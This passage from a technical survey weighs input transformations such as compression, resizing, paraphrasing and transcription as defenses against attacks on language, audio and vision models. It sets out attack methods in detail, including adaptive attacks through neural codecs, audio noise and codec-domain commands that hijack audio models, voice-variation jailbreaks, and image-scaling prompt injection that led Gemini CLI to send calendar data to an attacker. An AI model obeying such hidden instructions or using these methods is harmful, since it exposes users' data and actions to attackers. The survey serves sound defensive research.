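The neural codecs removed most of the damage. MP3 and Opus helped Whisper but made wav2vec 2.0 perform worse than it did under the attack alone, probably because the researchers used very strong compression to match the neural codecs.

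Next they tried an attack that took the defense into account, using the backward-pass approximation and averaging over random noise. With changes of up to 0.5% of the peak, Whisper's error rate was only about 7% with each neural codec. That should have raised suspicion, since an attack that ignored the defense had caused more errors with changes one-fifth as large.

The approximation assumes that a small change to the input causes a similar change to the output, which poorly describes picking the nearest codebook entry. When computing gradients, Prescott and colleagues replaced that choice with a weighted average of all the entries. An entry at distance d from the vector being quantized gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/τ), so nearer entries count for more. The attack lowers τ as it runs, which brings the average closer to the codec's real choice.

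Suppose a codebook contains only 0 and 10. The real codec turns both 4 and 4.5 into 0, so the attacker sees no difference between them. With τ = 20, the weighted average is 2.7 for 4 and 3.8 for 4.5, so the attacker can see that raising the value moves the output closer to 10. The real codec still processes the finished recording, so the attack has to work against it.

This attack caused substantially more errors than the other two when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had seemed best against unaware attackers because it removed the attack while keeping the speech, but that advantage largely disappeared against this attack. The remaining protection may be smaller than measured, since Prescott and colleagues did not tune the attack separately for each codec.

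Diffusion purification has been tested less on audio than on images. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* notes that most of the audio work concerns speech recognition. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) studies AudioPure, a diffusion purifier, in systems that check a speaker's identity. There seem to be no published tests of diffusion purification on audio-language models against informed attackers.

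### Noise played to an audio-language model

An audio-language model takes sound directly and can follow instructions it hears, so an attacker may try to command it by playing noise from a nearby speaker. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues showed this attack on Qwen2-Audio, an open model, in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025). They computed four seconds of noise that made the model respond as if it had heard "Hey Qwen", then played the noise on a laptop and recorded it with a phone.

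The attack never worked when the noise was computed without accounting for re-recording. The researchers then applied expectation over transformation to sound: while computing the noise, they shifted it in time, added random noise and blanked out random frequency bands. The attack worked every time with all three changes, and 70% of the time without the added random noise.

They then tried defenses that the attack was not designed to withstand. The table gives success rates over ten runs of the model for both the original digital file and the phone recording. Without a defense, both versions worked in all ten runs.

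| Defense | Digital file | Phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate × 0.4 or 0.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling rate × 0.8 or 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate × 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 25% to 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at 100% | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |

EnCodec stopped every attempt except at its mildest setting, 24 kilobits per second, where half the attempts with the digital file succeeded. The phone recording was easier to stop, presumably because the speaker and microphone had already weakened the attack. A defense that works on sound recorded in a room may therefore fail on an uploaded file.

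The sampling-rate results are harder to interpret. Raising the rate by a factor of 1.4 stopped both versions, even though it discards no frequencies. Qwen2-Audio expects 16 kHz, so the model may have received the audio as slower sound. A similar mismatch may also have affected the results at lower rates, where lost frequencies may only partly explain the effect.

The experiment used one model and one phrase, and nobody had tuned the noise to survive these defenses. Sadasivan and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about the defenses could adapt. They point out that time shifts also stopped their attack until they included them when computing the noise.

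### An attack built for codecs

In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) adapted an attack in this way for ordinary codecs. They ran a recording through EnCodec's encoder, changed the resulting vectors and decoded them back into sound, rather than adding noise to the sound wave. A codec's decoder mostly produces the kinds of sound that codecs try to preserve, so changes made this way are more likely to survive compression.

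At many steps, they also compressed the sound with Opus at a random quality and ran it through the target model, using the backward-pass approximation for Opus. They never used MP3 or AAC while computing the attack.

In one test, a bank customer's ordinary request contained a hidden command that made the model output a sentence such as a transfer confirmation. The table gives attack success rates on 50 recordings. The second column shows a comparison attack that used the same training and equally strong noise, but added the noise directly to the sound wave.

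| Compression | Wave attack, Qwen2-Audio | Codec attack, Qwen2-Audio | Codec attack, Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 kbps | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 24% | 80% | 76% |
| Opus, 128 kbps | 26% | 88% | 82% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 22% | 74% | 80% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 24% | 88% | 82% |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 0% | 2% | 66% |

On a third model, Audio Flamingo 3, the attack succeeded 40% to 48% of the time with Opus at 64 kbps or more. Compression at the quality used for calls and voice notes is therefore a poor defense against this attacker. Very strong compression worked better, but less so when the attacker prepared for it. In a related test with music at 32 kbps or below, an attack computed without Opus never worked, while one prepared for Opus succeeded up to 60% of the time.

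The codec attack places 88.4% of its energy below 4 kHz, versus 70.1% for the wave attack, so resampling to 8 kHz would leave most of that energy in place, although Roh and colleagues did not test this. AAC protected speech well for two of the three models, apparently because it rounds coarsely in the range the attack uses most. It protected music less, and the attack on Qwen2.5-Omni still succeeded up to 84% of the time in a copyright-checking task.

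The attack is limited because it requires the target model's parameters, and recordings made for one model did not work on the others. It is also loud. In the comparison on Qwen2-Audio, the noise was about half as strong as the speech, and in one test with music it was on average about as strong as the music. The words remained mostly intelligible, but a listener would probably notice something wrong. Volume alone doesn't explain the attack's success, since the equally loud wave attack mostly failed.

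Roh and colleagues didn't use EnCodec as the defender's codec, so they have not directly overturned Sadasivan and colleagues' result. Roh and colleagues' attack also skips EnCodec's rounding step, which a defender's copy would apply. But Prescott and colleagues have shown how to compute useful gradients through that step, so EnCodec's success in 2025 is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who combined the two methods.

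### Changing the voice instead of the signal

Some attacks use no hidden noise. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a speech generator to read harmful requests to ten open models. In one attack, they produced 20 spoken versions of each request, varying the language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. Another attack edited the recording, for instance by changing its pitch or converting it with a codec.

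They also tested VoiceShield, a classifier that blocks recordings it flags as harmful. VoiceShield is a filter, not an input transformation, because it leaves the recordings it accepts unchanged.

| Attack | No defense | VoiceShield |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Jailbreak prompt read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Request inside a story or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% |
| Best of several sound edits | 22.3% | 18.9% |
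| Best of 20 ways of speaking | 45.8% | 44.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all jailbreak prompts read aloud but barely affected the attack that searches over ways of speaking. Some of that attack's success comes from having 20 tries instead of one. Even so, resampling or compression would probably not help much, since a codec that keeps speech natural also keeps the accent and emotion.

Audio edits of the kind a defender might make, such as adding noise or converting between codecs, sometimes led a model to answer a request it would otherwise have refused. If a defense chooses its edits at random, an attacker could exploit this by resending a recording until one of the edits has that effect, as with random retokenization.

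### Transcription as a canonical form

Transcribing speech is the most drastic canonicalization of sound. Two recordings are equivalent if they contain the same words, and t is a speech recognizer meant to turn both into the same text. A language model f then receives only the transcript t(x). If t were perfect, the proof for known moves would apply, and no change of accent, emotion, speed or background noise could affect the answer.

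Real recognizers only approximate this. Whisper's small version got about one word in 20 wrong on clear recordings without an attack, so different recordings of the same sentence can produce different texts.

The recognizer also becomes the attacker's new target, as a paraphraser does. Attacks that make a recognizer output a chosen sentence are as old as the defenses in this section. But the command has to appear in the transcript, where a text filter or a person can check it, whereas noise can change an audio-language model's answer without becoming written words.

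Transcription doesn't stop attacks that rely on the words themselves. In Feng and colleagues' tests, putting a harmful request inside a story succeeded 37.6% of the time, and a perfect transcript would contain the whole story. It would also preserve the choice of language, one of the features they varied in their search over ways of speaking. The transcript therefore needs the same defenses as any other untrusted text.

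Developers have largely been moving from chains of separate programs to single models that process sound directly, according to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Some of these models turn sound into tokens from a fixed list, which is a milder form of canonicalization. Luo and colleagues warn that this can discard sounds that matter for safety, while models that keep the continuous signal give attackers more to exploit. A transcript loses even more than tokens do, including the speaker's tone.

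A system can get part of the benefit by transcribing the recording for a safety filter while sending the original sound to the model. But the filter and the model then receive different inputs, as can happen with hidden characters in text, and noise left out of the transcript can still carry a command to the model.

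## What do these defenses cost in ordinary use?

A defense that transforms every input mostly affects people who are not attacking the model. How much they lose depends mainly on how much exact detail their task needs. Summarizing an email or describing a photograph usually still works after paraphrasing or compression, but reading small print often doesn't. There is also good reason to worry about code, quotations and numbers.

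### Answer quality after rewriting text

Jain and colleagues measured the drop in performance on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions on which a judge compares each answer with a reference answer. Shi and colleagues had Gemini summarize 1,000 spam emails that contained no attack, using ten different prompts, and scored the summaries automatically. Pai counted how often a model completed a task about a document. In the table, "old" means models released before mid-2025.

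| Transformation | Measure | Without → with | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased prompt | AlpacaEval | About 10% lower | Vicuna, Alpaca (old) |
| Paraphrased prompt | AlpacaEval | About 15% lower | Guanaco (old) |
| Retokenized prompt, 40% of merges skipped | AlpacaEval win rate | 54.4% → 47.6% | Vicuna (old) |
| Retokenized prompt, 40% of merges skipped | AlpacaEval win rate | 53.2% → 48.9% | Guanaco (old) |
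| Paraphrased email | Summary score | 0.287 → 0.305 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (old) |
| Paraphrased email | Summary score | 0.297 → 0.316 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) |
| Paraphrased document | Tasks completed | 75.0% → 87.2% | Llama 3.1 8B (old) |
| Paraphrased document | Tasks completed | 72.2% → 78.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash (old) |
| Paraphrased document | Tasks completed | 94.4% → 97.2% | Claude Haiku 4.5 |

A current paraphraser would probably cause smaller AlpacaEval losses than Jain and colleagues measured. They limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, which leaves little room for a long instruction. ChatGPT also sometimes answered a prompt instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then sometimes just thanked the user for the information.

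The summary scores rose slightly, but by little compared with their standard deviation of about 0.08, so it is safer to read them as showing no loss than an improvement. Pai's figures are weak evidence about ordinary use because every document in that test contained an attack. Some of the gain must come from models no longer being distracted by the attack.

A win rate also only compares one model with another. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) argues that testers should also score answers against known correct ones, with a measure suited to each task. One of its examples is grammar correction, which paraphrasing could ruin completely. If the paraphraser fixes the mistakes first, the model can't show the user where they were.

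A model can still summarize a paraphrased document because a summary needs only the main points, which a document often makes more than once. Other tasks depend on details that appear once and must stay exact. Renaming one variable can break a program, and rewording a quotation makes it inaccurate. The risk is higher for long prompts because they contain more details. If a paraphraser keeps each detail with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it keeps all the details in a 50-detail prompt only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time.

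Shi and colleagues expect a loss on complicated prompts and say their emails may not have shown it. They also expect a cheaper, weaker paraphraser to lose more detail. Jain and colleagues suspected that paraphrasing would also do more harm to prompts containing worked examples. There seem to be no published measurements of how paraphrasing affects code, quotations or names, so an operator whose users depend on them would have to measure the effect.

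### What compression and resizing do to documents

JPEG and resizing remove an attacker's noise by discarding fine detail, but small letters depend on that detail because their strokes are thin. On a page scanned at 72 dots per inch, ten-point type is ten pixels tall, and a lower-case "e" is only about five.

Researchers have measured the effect on several tasks. *MM-OptBench* (2026) has models formulate optimization problems from pictures and text. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) has them find inconsistencies in scientific papers. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) tests models on questions about documents deliberately turned into poor scans, with a stamp across each page. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asks models to identify the font, size, style and color of printed text. *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (Zhang,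 Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 compression methods on open models.

| Change to the image | Task | Effect on score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width and height × 0.6 | Optimization problems | 16.1% → 15.6% | Average of three |
| Width and height × 0.4 | Optimization problems | 16.1% → 11.0% | Average of three |
| Width and height × 0.2 | Optimization problems | 16.1% → 2.4% | Average of three |
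| 72 dpi instead of 144 | Inconsistencies in papers | 20.1% lower | InternVL3.5 38B, the worst affected |
| 72-dpi gray JPEG with stamp | Document questions | 0.825 → 0.756 | A vision-language reader |
| JPEG | Fonts and styles | 10.2 points lower | Gemini-3-Flash |
| Blur | Fonts and styles | 17.3 points lower | Gemini-3-Flash |
| Strong JPEG | Reading text | 33 points lower | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (old) |
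| Strong JPEG | Questions about photos | 13 points lower | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (old) |

Moderate shrinking often doesn't hurt accuracy, but accuracy drops quickly once letters become illegible. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) gave models questions as pictures of text, and most kept their accuracy down to half resolution. In *FinDocMRE* (2026), a test on financial documents, GPT-5 improved as resolution rose from 60 to 110 dpi and gained little after that. Simple drawings can be shrunk and compressed further with little loss. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) reports exact transcriptions of 167 of 170 diagrams from the original images, 165 at half resolution and 160 after JPEG compression at quality 10.

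Whether a transformation measurably lowers accuracy depends on the task. *PaperScorer* (2026) predicts from page images whether a conference will accept a paper. Squeezing ten pages into one image cut the text a model could recover word for word from about 80% to 30%, but accuracy at predicting acceptance fell only from 68.3% to 66.1%, because layout and figures were still visible. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025) found that questions needing no fine detail dominate current benchmarks. An operator who tests a transformation on such a benchmark could easily miss that it leaves the system unable to read documents such as invoices.

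Methods that redraw the picture can damage text in an image more than JPEG does. StableCodec, a codec that uses a generative model to fill in detail, lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by only 5 points on questions about photos but by 66 points on reading text. A generated letter can look sharp and still be wrong. Diffusion purifiers may carry the same risk when they add a lot of noise.

A model may also guess missing text from context. On the degraded scans in *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both*, Tesseract, a conventional text-recognition program, brought the score down to 0.244. The vision-language reader did far better, partly because it could infer the standard prefixes of paragraph labels from context. Context helps much less with an account number, and a wrong guess may look as plausible as a right one.

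Compression can lower a model's accuracy by destroying information or because the model is not used to compressed images. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL on compressed images and attributed the loss that retraining reversed to the model's unfamiliarity with them.

| Test, with strong JPEG | Original image | Compressed | Compressed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
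| Is a given object in the picture? | 86.2 | 49.9 | 79.4 |
| General questions about the picture | 73.8 | 60.6 | 64.3 |

Retraining recovered most of the loss on the first test but less than a third on the second. It may also weaken the defense. The researchers' adapter trains the model to represent a compressed picture the same way as the original, and Gao and colleagues showed that a transformation gives less protection to a model that is insensitive to it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this adapter makes attacks easier.

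### What sound loses

A neural codec represents speech as a series of frames, and fewer frames per second mean less detail. In *Next Tokens Denoising for Speech Synthesis* (2025), speech rebuilt by a standard method at lower frame rates had more word errors and sounded less like the original speaker, especially below 20 frames per second. At 16 frames per second, the word error rate was 2.80% and the speaker similarity score was 0.904. The paper's own codec scored slightly better on both measures at 12.5 frames per second, so the codec's design matters as well as its frame rate.

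In *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs*, Gichamba and Busogi (2026) studied a sudden drop in quality that an earlier paper had found at 6.25 frames per second. They traced it to training clips that were too short to give the decoder enough context. With longer clips, word errors increased gradually as the frame rate fell, even down to 1.6 frames per second. Both papers tested codecs built for generating speech, so neither shows how well an audio-language model would perform on the codecs' output.

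Ordinary compression can do more harm than the attack it is meant to stop, as it did for one of Prescott and colleagues' recognizers. Resampling to 8 kHz removes the frequencies above 4 kHz, which carry much of the difference between "s" and "f". That matters little in a familiar sentence but a lot when someone spells out a name. Nobody seems to have measured this effect on current audio-language models.

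After transcription, "fine" looks the same whether it expressed agreement or anger. Unless the recognizer adds labels, the transcript also omits who was speaking and background sounds such as a smoke alarm. This hardly matters for dictation, but transcription removes the input an assistant needs to notice a caller's distress or answer a question about a piece of music.

### Refusals of harmless requests

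Unlike most input transformations, a paraphraser can refuse an input. Shi and colleagues warn that a paraphraser with stricter rules than the target model may decline to reword something the target would have answered.

For comparison with other defenses, Feng and colleagues gave ten audio-language models 100 harmless spoken requests. With no defense, the models refused 17.1% of them on average. VoiceShield, the filter that blocks suspicious recordings, raised this to 30.7%, and a system prompt with instructions to be careful raised it to 46.1%. The prompt also reduced average attack success more, from 24.5% to 6.4%, while VoiceShield reduced it to 16.5%.

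Paraphrasing can reduce refusals. In Pai's test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 39 of 180 legitimate tasks without a defense and none after paraphrasing, presumably because rewriting removed the suspicious wording. Llama Guard 4, a filter that blocks whole documents, lowered the share of tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed from 75.0% to 64.4%.

Users can see a refusal and try again, but they may never find out that an answer was based on a misread figure or a dropped condition. A transformation can therefore have a low refusal rate and still make the model less reliable in ordinary use.

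### Delay and computing

Unicode normalization, resizing and JPEG compression take very little time compared with running a large model. Paraphrasing needs a second model, and Pai estimates that it adds one to two seconds and $0.001 to $0.003 per document, or $1,000 to $3,000 per million.

A paraphraser has to finish before the main model can start, so its delay adds directly to the response time. At the delay Pai estimates, an agent that opens 20 pages one after another would wait an extra 20 to 40 seconds. A filter can run alongside the main model, and the system can discard the answer if the filter flags the request. VoiceShield took 0.136 seconds per recording, and it saved time on the requests it blocked because the model didn't have to answer them.

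Retokenization needs no second model but produces more tokens. Shi and colleagues estimate that spotlighting, which also breaks text up, roughly doubles the tokens in untrusted text. This added only 100 to 200 tokens to their typical prompts, because most of a prompt was trusted. Defenses that vote over several altered copies take far more compute, since ten copies require ten runs of the main model.

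Shrinking images can save computing because many models use fewer tokens for smaller pictures, but some of the saving is lost if the model can no longer read the image. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, Alonso and Lapata (2026) gave seven models documents with tables as images and limited the tokens per table. Transcription held up at 256 tokens or more (about 512 by 512 pixels for the Qwen models they tested) and got much worse below that. With smaller images, models misread cells, hesitated over illegible ones and wrote longer chains of reasoning, but their answers were still less accurate.

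### Who bears the cost

Deleting every zero-width character leaves most English text unchanged, but Graves warns that it can break Indic scripts and emoji. In several Indic scripts, an invisible joiner controls how neighboring letters combine. Persian uses a non-joiner to keep parts of a word apart, and deleting it produces what looks like a spelling mistake. The emoji of a woman juggling has a joiner between the juggler and the female sign, and without it the reader sees a juggler followed by a separate symbol. Deleting only suspicious runs of these characters, as Graves recommends, would preserve most legitimate joiners.

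Removing accents also does more harm outside English. The cleaning procedure that Mady and colleagues used on English text would turn the Spanish "papá" (dad) into "papa" (potato) and misspell many people's names.

Retokenization has a similar bias, since models handle unusual splits better in some languages than in others. A speech recognizer that makes more mistakes with a particular accent would give worse results to everyone who has it. Feng and colleagues also warn that audio models may be less safe for some accents, ages and languages, but they did not measure differences between groups of users. Average scores hide these effects, so a fair test would report results by language and accent.

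### Transforming only suspicious inputs

Jain and colleagues proposed reducing the effect on ordinary use by running a detector first and paraphrasing only the prompts it flags. Their detector measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. It caught nearly all the gibberish suffixes, but it also flagged an average of 6.3% of harmless prompts, or 8.9% when it checked the text in short windows. Refusing that many harmless prompts would be unacceptable, though paraphrasing them might be acceptable.

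Suppose transforming an input causes a quality loss or delay of c. If only flagged inputs are transformed and the detector flags a share q of harmless ones, the average for harmless inputs falls from c to qc, plus the detector's overhead. With q = 8.9%, a 10% loss of quality falls to an average of about 0.9%. The average delay from paraphrasing falls from one or two seconds to less than 0.2 seconds, although anyone whose prompt is flagged still waits the full time.

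This estimate is reliable only if flagged prompts are typical, and they probably aren't. Code, lists of names and unusual formats are harder to predict than ordinary sentences, so a perplexity detector may send the paraphraser the prompts that rewording damages most. It may also flag prompts from second-language writers more often, since grammatical mistakes raise perplexity.

The effect on protection can be much worse. If the detector catches a share d of attacks, the overall success rate is

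A = (1 − d) · a₀ + d · a₁,

where a₀ is the success rate of the attacks it misses and a₁ is the success rate of those it catches, after transformation. When d is zero, the transformation might as well not be there.

Shi and colleagues tested a perplexity detector on attacks against Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model, and set it to flag 1% of harmless emails. It caught 75% of Beam Search attacks, which contain random tokens, but none of the Actor Critic or TAP attacks, which are in ordinary language. Paraphrasing every email stopped nearly all of the Actor Critic attacks and about half of the TAP attacks, but paraphrasing only the flagged emails would have stopped none of them.

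An informed attacker can also target the detector, because text that gets past it reaches the model without being paraphrased. In 2023 this was difficult with gibberish. When Jain and colleagues tuned suffixes to look more predictable, the best version, which had ten tokens, got past the short-window detector only 32% of the time. Fluent attacks don't have this problem. On Gemini 2.0, TAP succeeded 99.8% of the time with a perplexity filter in place, even though nobody had adapted it to the filter.

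A more sensitive detector would help, and a system that transforms suspicious inputs can tolerate more false alarms than one that blocks them, but only up to a point. Shi and colleagues tried a language model as the detector. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it caught more than 95% of each kind of attack but also flagged 31.1% of harmless emails. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it flagged 82.1% of harmless emails, so many that the operator might as well transform every input. They suspect that training on harmful content made the detector oversensitive to spam.

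Against prompt injection, choosing which inputs to rewrite by their source is more reliable than choosing by how suspicious they look. A system can leave the user's own request alone and rewrite only emails, web pages and other outside text. An attacker can't get around this rule by changing the wording, because the system knows where the text came from. The rule doesn't protect against jailbreaks, and rewriting still damages outside documents whose exact wording matters.

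A system could also decide which inputs to transform according to what the task needs. Alonso and Lapata had models find the relevant tables in shrunken copies and then read only those at full size. On long financial documents, this used 41% fewer tokens than reading everything at full size and raised accuracy by five points. They designed the method to save computing. If it were used as a defense, an attacker would only need to make a malicious table look relevant, because the model reads the chosen tables untransformed.

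## Can resizing or compression itself create an attack?

Resizing and compression can create attacks as well as stop them. Many different large images shrink to the same small one, and an attacker can choose which large one to submit. A person who looks at the large image may therefore miss an instruction that appears in the small one the model receives, or see something that the small one lacks. The same mismatch can occur when a filter and a model read different versions of a text. An attacker can also make a learned codec reconstruct a different image altogether.

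### Content that appears in the small picture

Shrinking an image by a factor of four in each direction with nearest-neighbor sampling keeps one pixel from every block of 16. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels controls the whole small image while altering 6.25% of the large one. Suppose the attacker wants a black letter to appear on a light wall with a brightness of 200. Setting one pixel in 16 to zero across the letter's area makes the letter completely black in the small image. In the large image, it lowers the area's average brightness only from 200 to 187.5, and a viewer could easily take the scattered dark pixels for texture.

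*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) gives two conditions for success. The attacker starts with a harmless source picture S and a target picture T, and adds a change Δ to S. After shrinking, the result must look like T, but at full size it must still look like S. With M as the matrix that does the resizing, the attacker needs a small Δ for which

M(S + Δ) ≈ T.

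Sitawarin and colleagues solved almost the same equation to make adversarial noise survive resizing, but their small picture still looked like the original. In this attack, the small picture T can show anything. *Adversarial RAW* (Li and Chen, 2022) includes examples in which shrinking the image turns a ferry into a truck and a dog into a cat.

Xiao and colleagues introduced the attack in 2019. The attacker must know the resizer but not the model, so one picture can work against every model that uses the same resizer and input size. The attack also helps plant a backdoor in training data, since a person who checks the full-size pictures may find nothing wrong while the model trains on the small ones. Li and Chen later altered raw sensor data so that the camera's processing would produce the attack picture. This requires unusual access, but it shows that the attack can work even when other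 processing comes before the resizer.

Quiring and colleagues explained the cause in 2020. Bilinear and bicubic resizing blend several pixels into one, which should make the attack harder, but many programs read a fixed number of pixels around each sampling point no matter how much they shrink the picture. If a program using bicubic resizing shrinks a picture by a factor of ten in each direction, each new pixel stands for 100 old ones, but the program reads only 16 of them and ignores the other 84. Other programs widen the filter as the shrinking factor grows, so they don't skip any pixels.

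Area averaging, one of the remedies that Quiring and colleagues recommended, gives every pixel in the block equal weight. To turn the wall from 200 to 0 in the small picture, the attacker must now set all 16 pixels to 0, which makes the black letter plainly visible at full size. Another of their remedies uses the surrounding pixels to rebuild the ones that the resizer will read. *Decamouflage* (2020) argues that the remedies don't fit existing resizing algorithms and that rebuilding pixels lowers picture quality, so it proposes detecting attacks instead.

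An early detection method shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. The resizing blurs an ordinary photograph but turns an attack picture into a different image. Another method compares histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness level. It is weaker because a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are, so two very different pictures can have the same histogram.

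*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) found that most of these defenses fail when the attacker also targets the model behind the resizer. The attacker saw only the system's final decisions and chose queries that accounted for the resizer, its defense and the model together. Scaling defenses are meant to stop the small picture from showing something entirely different, but a classifier may go wrong after a change of a few brightness levels. With area averaging, an attacker can raise a pixel in the small picture by 8 levels by raising each of the 16 pixels behind it by 8 levels, which is still hard to see. The study also demonstrated the attack on a commercial image-analysis service.

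### Hidden instructions in production systems

Early image-scaling attacks mostly targeted classifiers that needed images of one fixed size. Newer models are less strict about size, but the software around them often still shrinks large uploads. The consequences are now worse, because the text that appears when the image is shrunk can instruct a model that has access to tools.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated an attack created by resizing on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for Gemini. The researchers connected the tool to Zapier, a service that lets the model act in other applications. A user then uploaded a picture that looked harmless. When the system shrank the picture, text appeared in a dark area, but Gemini CLI never showed the user the smaller version. Gemini followed the text and sent the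 user's Google Calendar data to an attacker's email address.

The researchers also got the attack to work on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio made the mismatch worse by displaying the full-size picture while the model received the small one. For each system, the researchers first had to work out the resizing method from test pictures, much as other attackers have done for image classifiers. They don't report success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack worked in real products but not how reliably.

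The theft of calendar data also required a permissive setting. According to Trail of Bits, the default configuration for Zapier's connector set Gemini CLI to trust it, and Gemini CLI then ran every Zapier action without asking. AllMind AI, a market-news service, reports that Google acknowledged the research but said the risk arises only when a user has manually turned off safeguards, and so is not a vulnerability in the default product. These descriptions can both be accurate, since the unsafe default came with the connector rather than with Gemini CLI. But a user who copies a recommended configuration has hardly decided to turn off a safeguard. Google's reply also concerns only the data theft. Text that appears when an image is shrunk can still distort a model's answer when no tools are connected.

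*Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the summary of a conference talk on this attack, also lists audio transformations and dithering (imitating missing shades with dots) as steps that attackers might exploit. Audio resampling can skip samples much as image scaling skips pixels. Without a filter, it turns high tones into lower ones, so sounds too high for people to hear could in principle reach a model as speech.

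### How small the picture has to be

The newest measurements, in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), use text hidden in a different way. An image generator drew busy scenes, such as woven fabric or dense leaves, whose broad light and dark areas spell out words. At full size, the fine texture distracts from the letters. Shrinking the image averages the texture away and leaves the letters.

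The researchers tested 300 such pictures on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash. Each model described every picture at 512 by 512 pixels and again after it was shrunk. An attack counted as successful if the hidden words appeared only in the second description.

| Size after shrinking | Average success | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% | 54.3% to 62.7% |
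| 128 × 128 | 17.68% | 7.0% to 30.7% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% | at most 10.7% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% | at most 10.7% |

The attack therefore works well only under extreme shrinking. Zhao and colleagues call the 64-pixel setting a stress test and don't assume that any of the four services shrinks pictures that far. A picture could still end up that small if it is part of a large page that the system shrinks. The researchers counted an attack as successful if a model mentioned the words, and didn't test whether a person could read them at full size.

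In a test with web pages, agents also reported hidden instructions far more often than they obeyed them. The pictures raised the share of cases in which an agent reported the hidden words from 37.3% to 67.7% with Gemini-3-Flash and from 12.7% to 30.3% with GPT-4o. The share in which the agent took an action the attacker wanted rose only from 2.3% to 4.0% with Gemini-3-Flash and from 1.7% to 3.7% with GPT-4o. If each figure covers all 300 pictures, these last two increases amount to five and six cases, which could be chance.

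In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report higher success rates, from 84.5% to 91%. They revised each picture after seeing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reply, but they tested only that model and only 20 pictures.

Area averaging defeats attacks that depend on skipped pixels, but it doesn't help against pictures like those of Zhao and colleagues, where the letters are spread over all the pixels and averaging brings them out. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defense and 67% with area averaging. Blurring, a median filter, random masking, and JPEG followed by area averaging all left the success rate between 67% and 69%.

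### Content that disappears

Averaging pairs of pixels sends both (100, 100) and (60, 140) to 100. The first pair is flat gray and the second is a visible edge, but the small picture is the same for both. The difference between them, (−40, +40), is a null pattern, meaning a change that the resizer turns into zero. If d is a null pattern, then Md = 0, and so

M(x + d) = Mx + Md = Mx

for every picture x. An attacker can add d to any picture whose pixels have room for it, and the model will receive exactly what it would have received without it.

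*Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) proves that every downscaler that uses fixed-point arithmetic has null patterns, which are nonzero pixel changes that leave its output unchanged. Such a downscaler multiplies pixels by whole-number weights, as several widely used image processors do. Suppose it shrinks every p columns of pixels to q columns, where p is larger than q. Keeping the output unchanged gives q equations in p unknown pixel changes. Because there are more unknowns than equations, a nonzero solution always exists, and because the weights are whole numbers, that solution can be made up of fractions. Multiplying it by a common denominator gives the whole numbers that pixel values require. The full proof uses polynomials in place of numbers because the filter for one group of columns usually overlaps the next group.

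Bicubic resizing to half size shows how the cancellation works. Apart from a common factor, the filter's weights are −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3, and the smallest null pattern is (1, −3, 3, −1). When the pattern lines up with the first four weights, its contribution is

1·(−3) + (−3)·(−9) + 3·29 + (−1)·111 = −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0.

The filter also gives zero at the other positions where it overlaps the pattern. Multiplying the pattern by 20 produces stripes that change brightness by up to 60 levels, which are easy to see at full size but do not appear in the small picture.

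An attacker can use a null pattern only if it fits the range of pixel values, so no change can exceed 255. Cakiroglu and colleagues calculated how large the patterns must be for different filters. Each number in the table is the largest single change in a pattern they found, and "none" means they proved that no pattern of the type they construct can fit this range.

| Filter | 1.5× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 6× | 8× |
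|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | none | 3 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Bilinear | none | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Box (area averaging) | not settled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lanczos (a sharper filter) | none | none | none | not settled | 35 | 16 |

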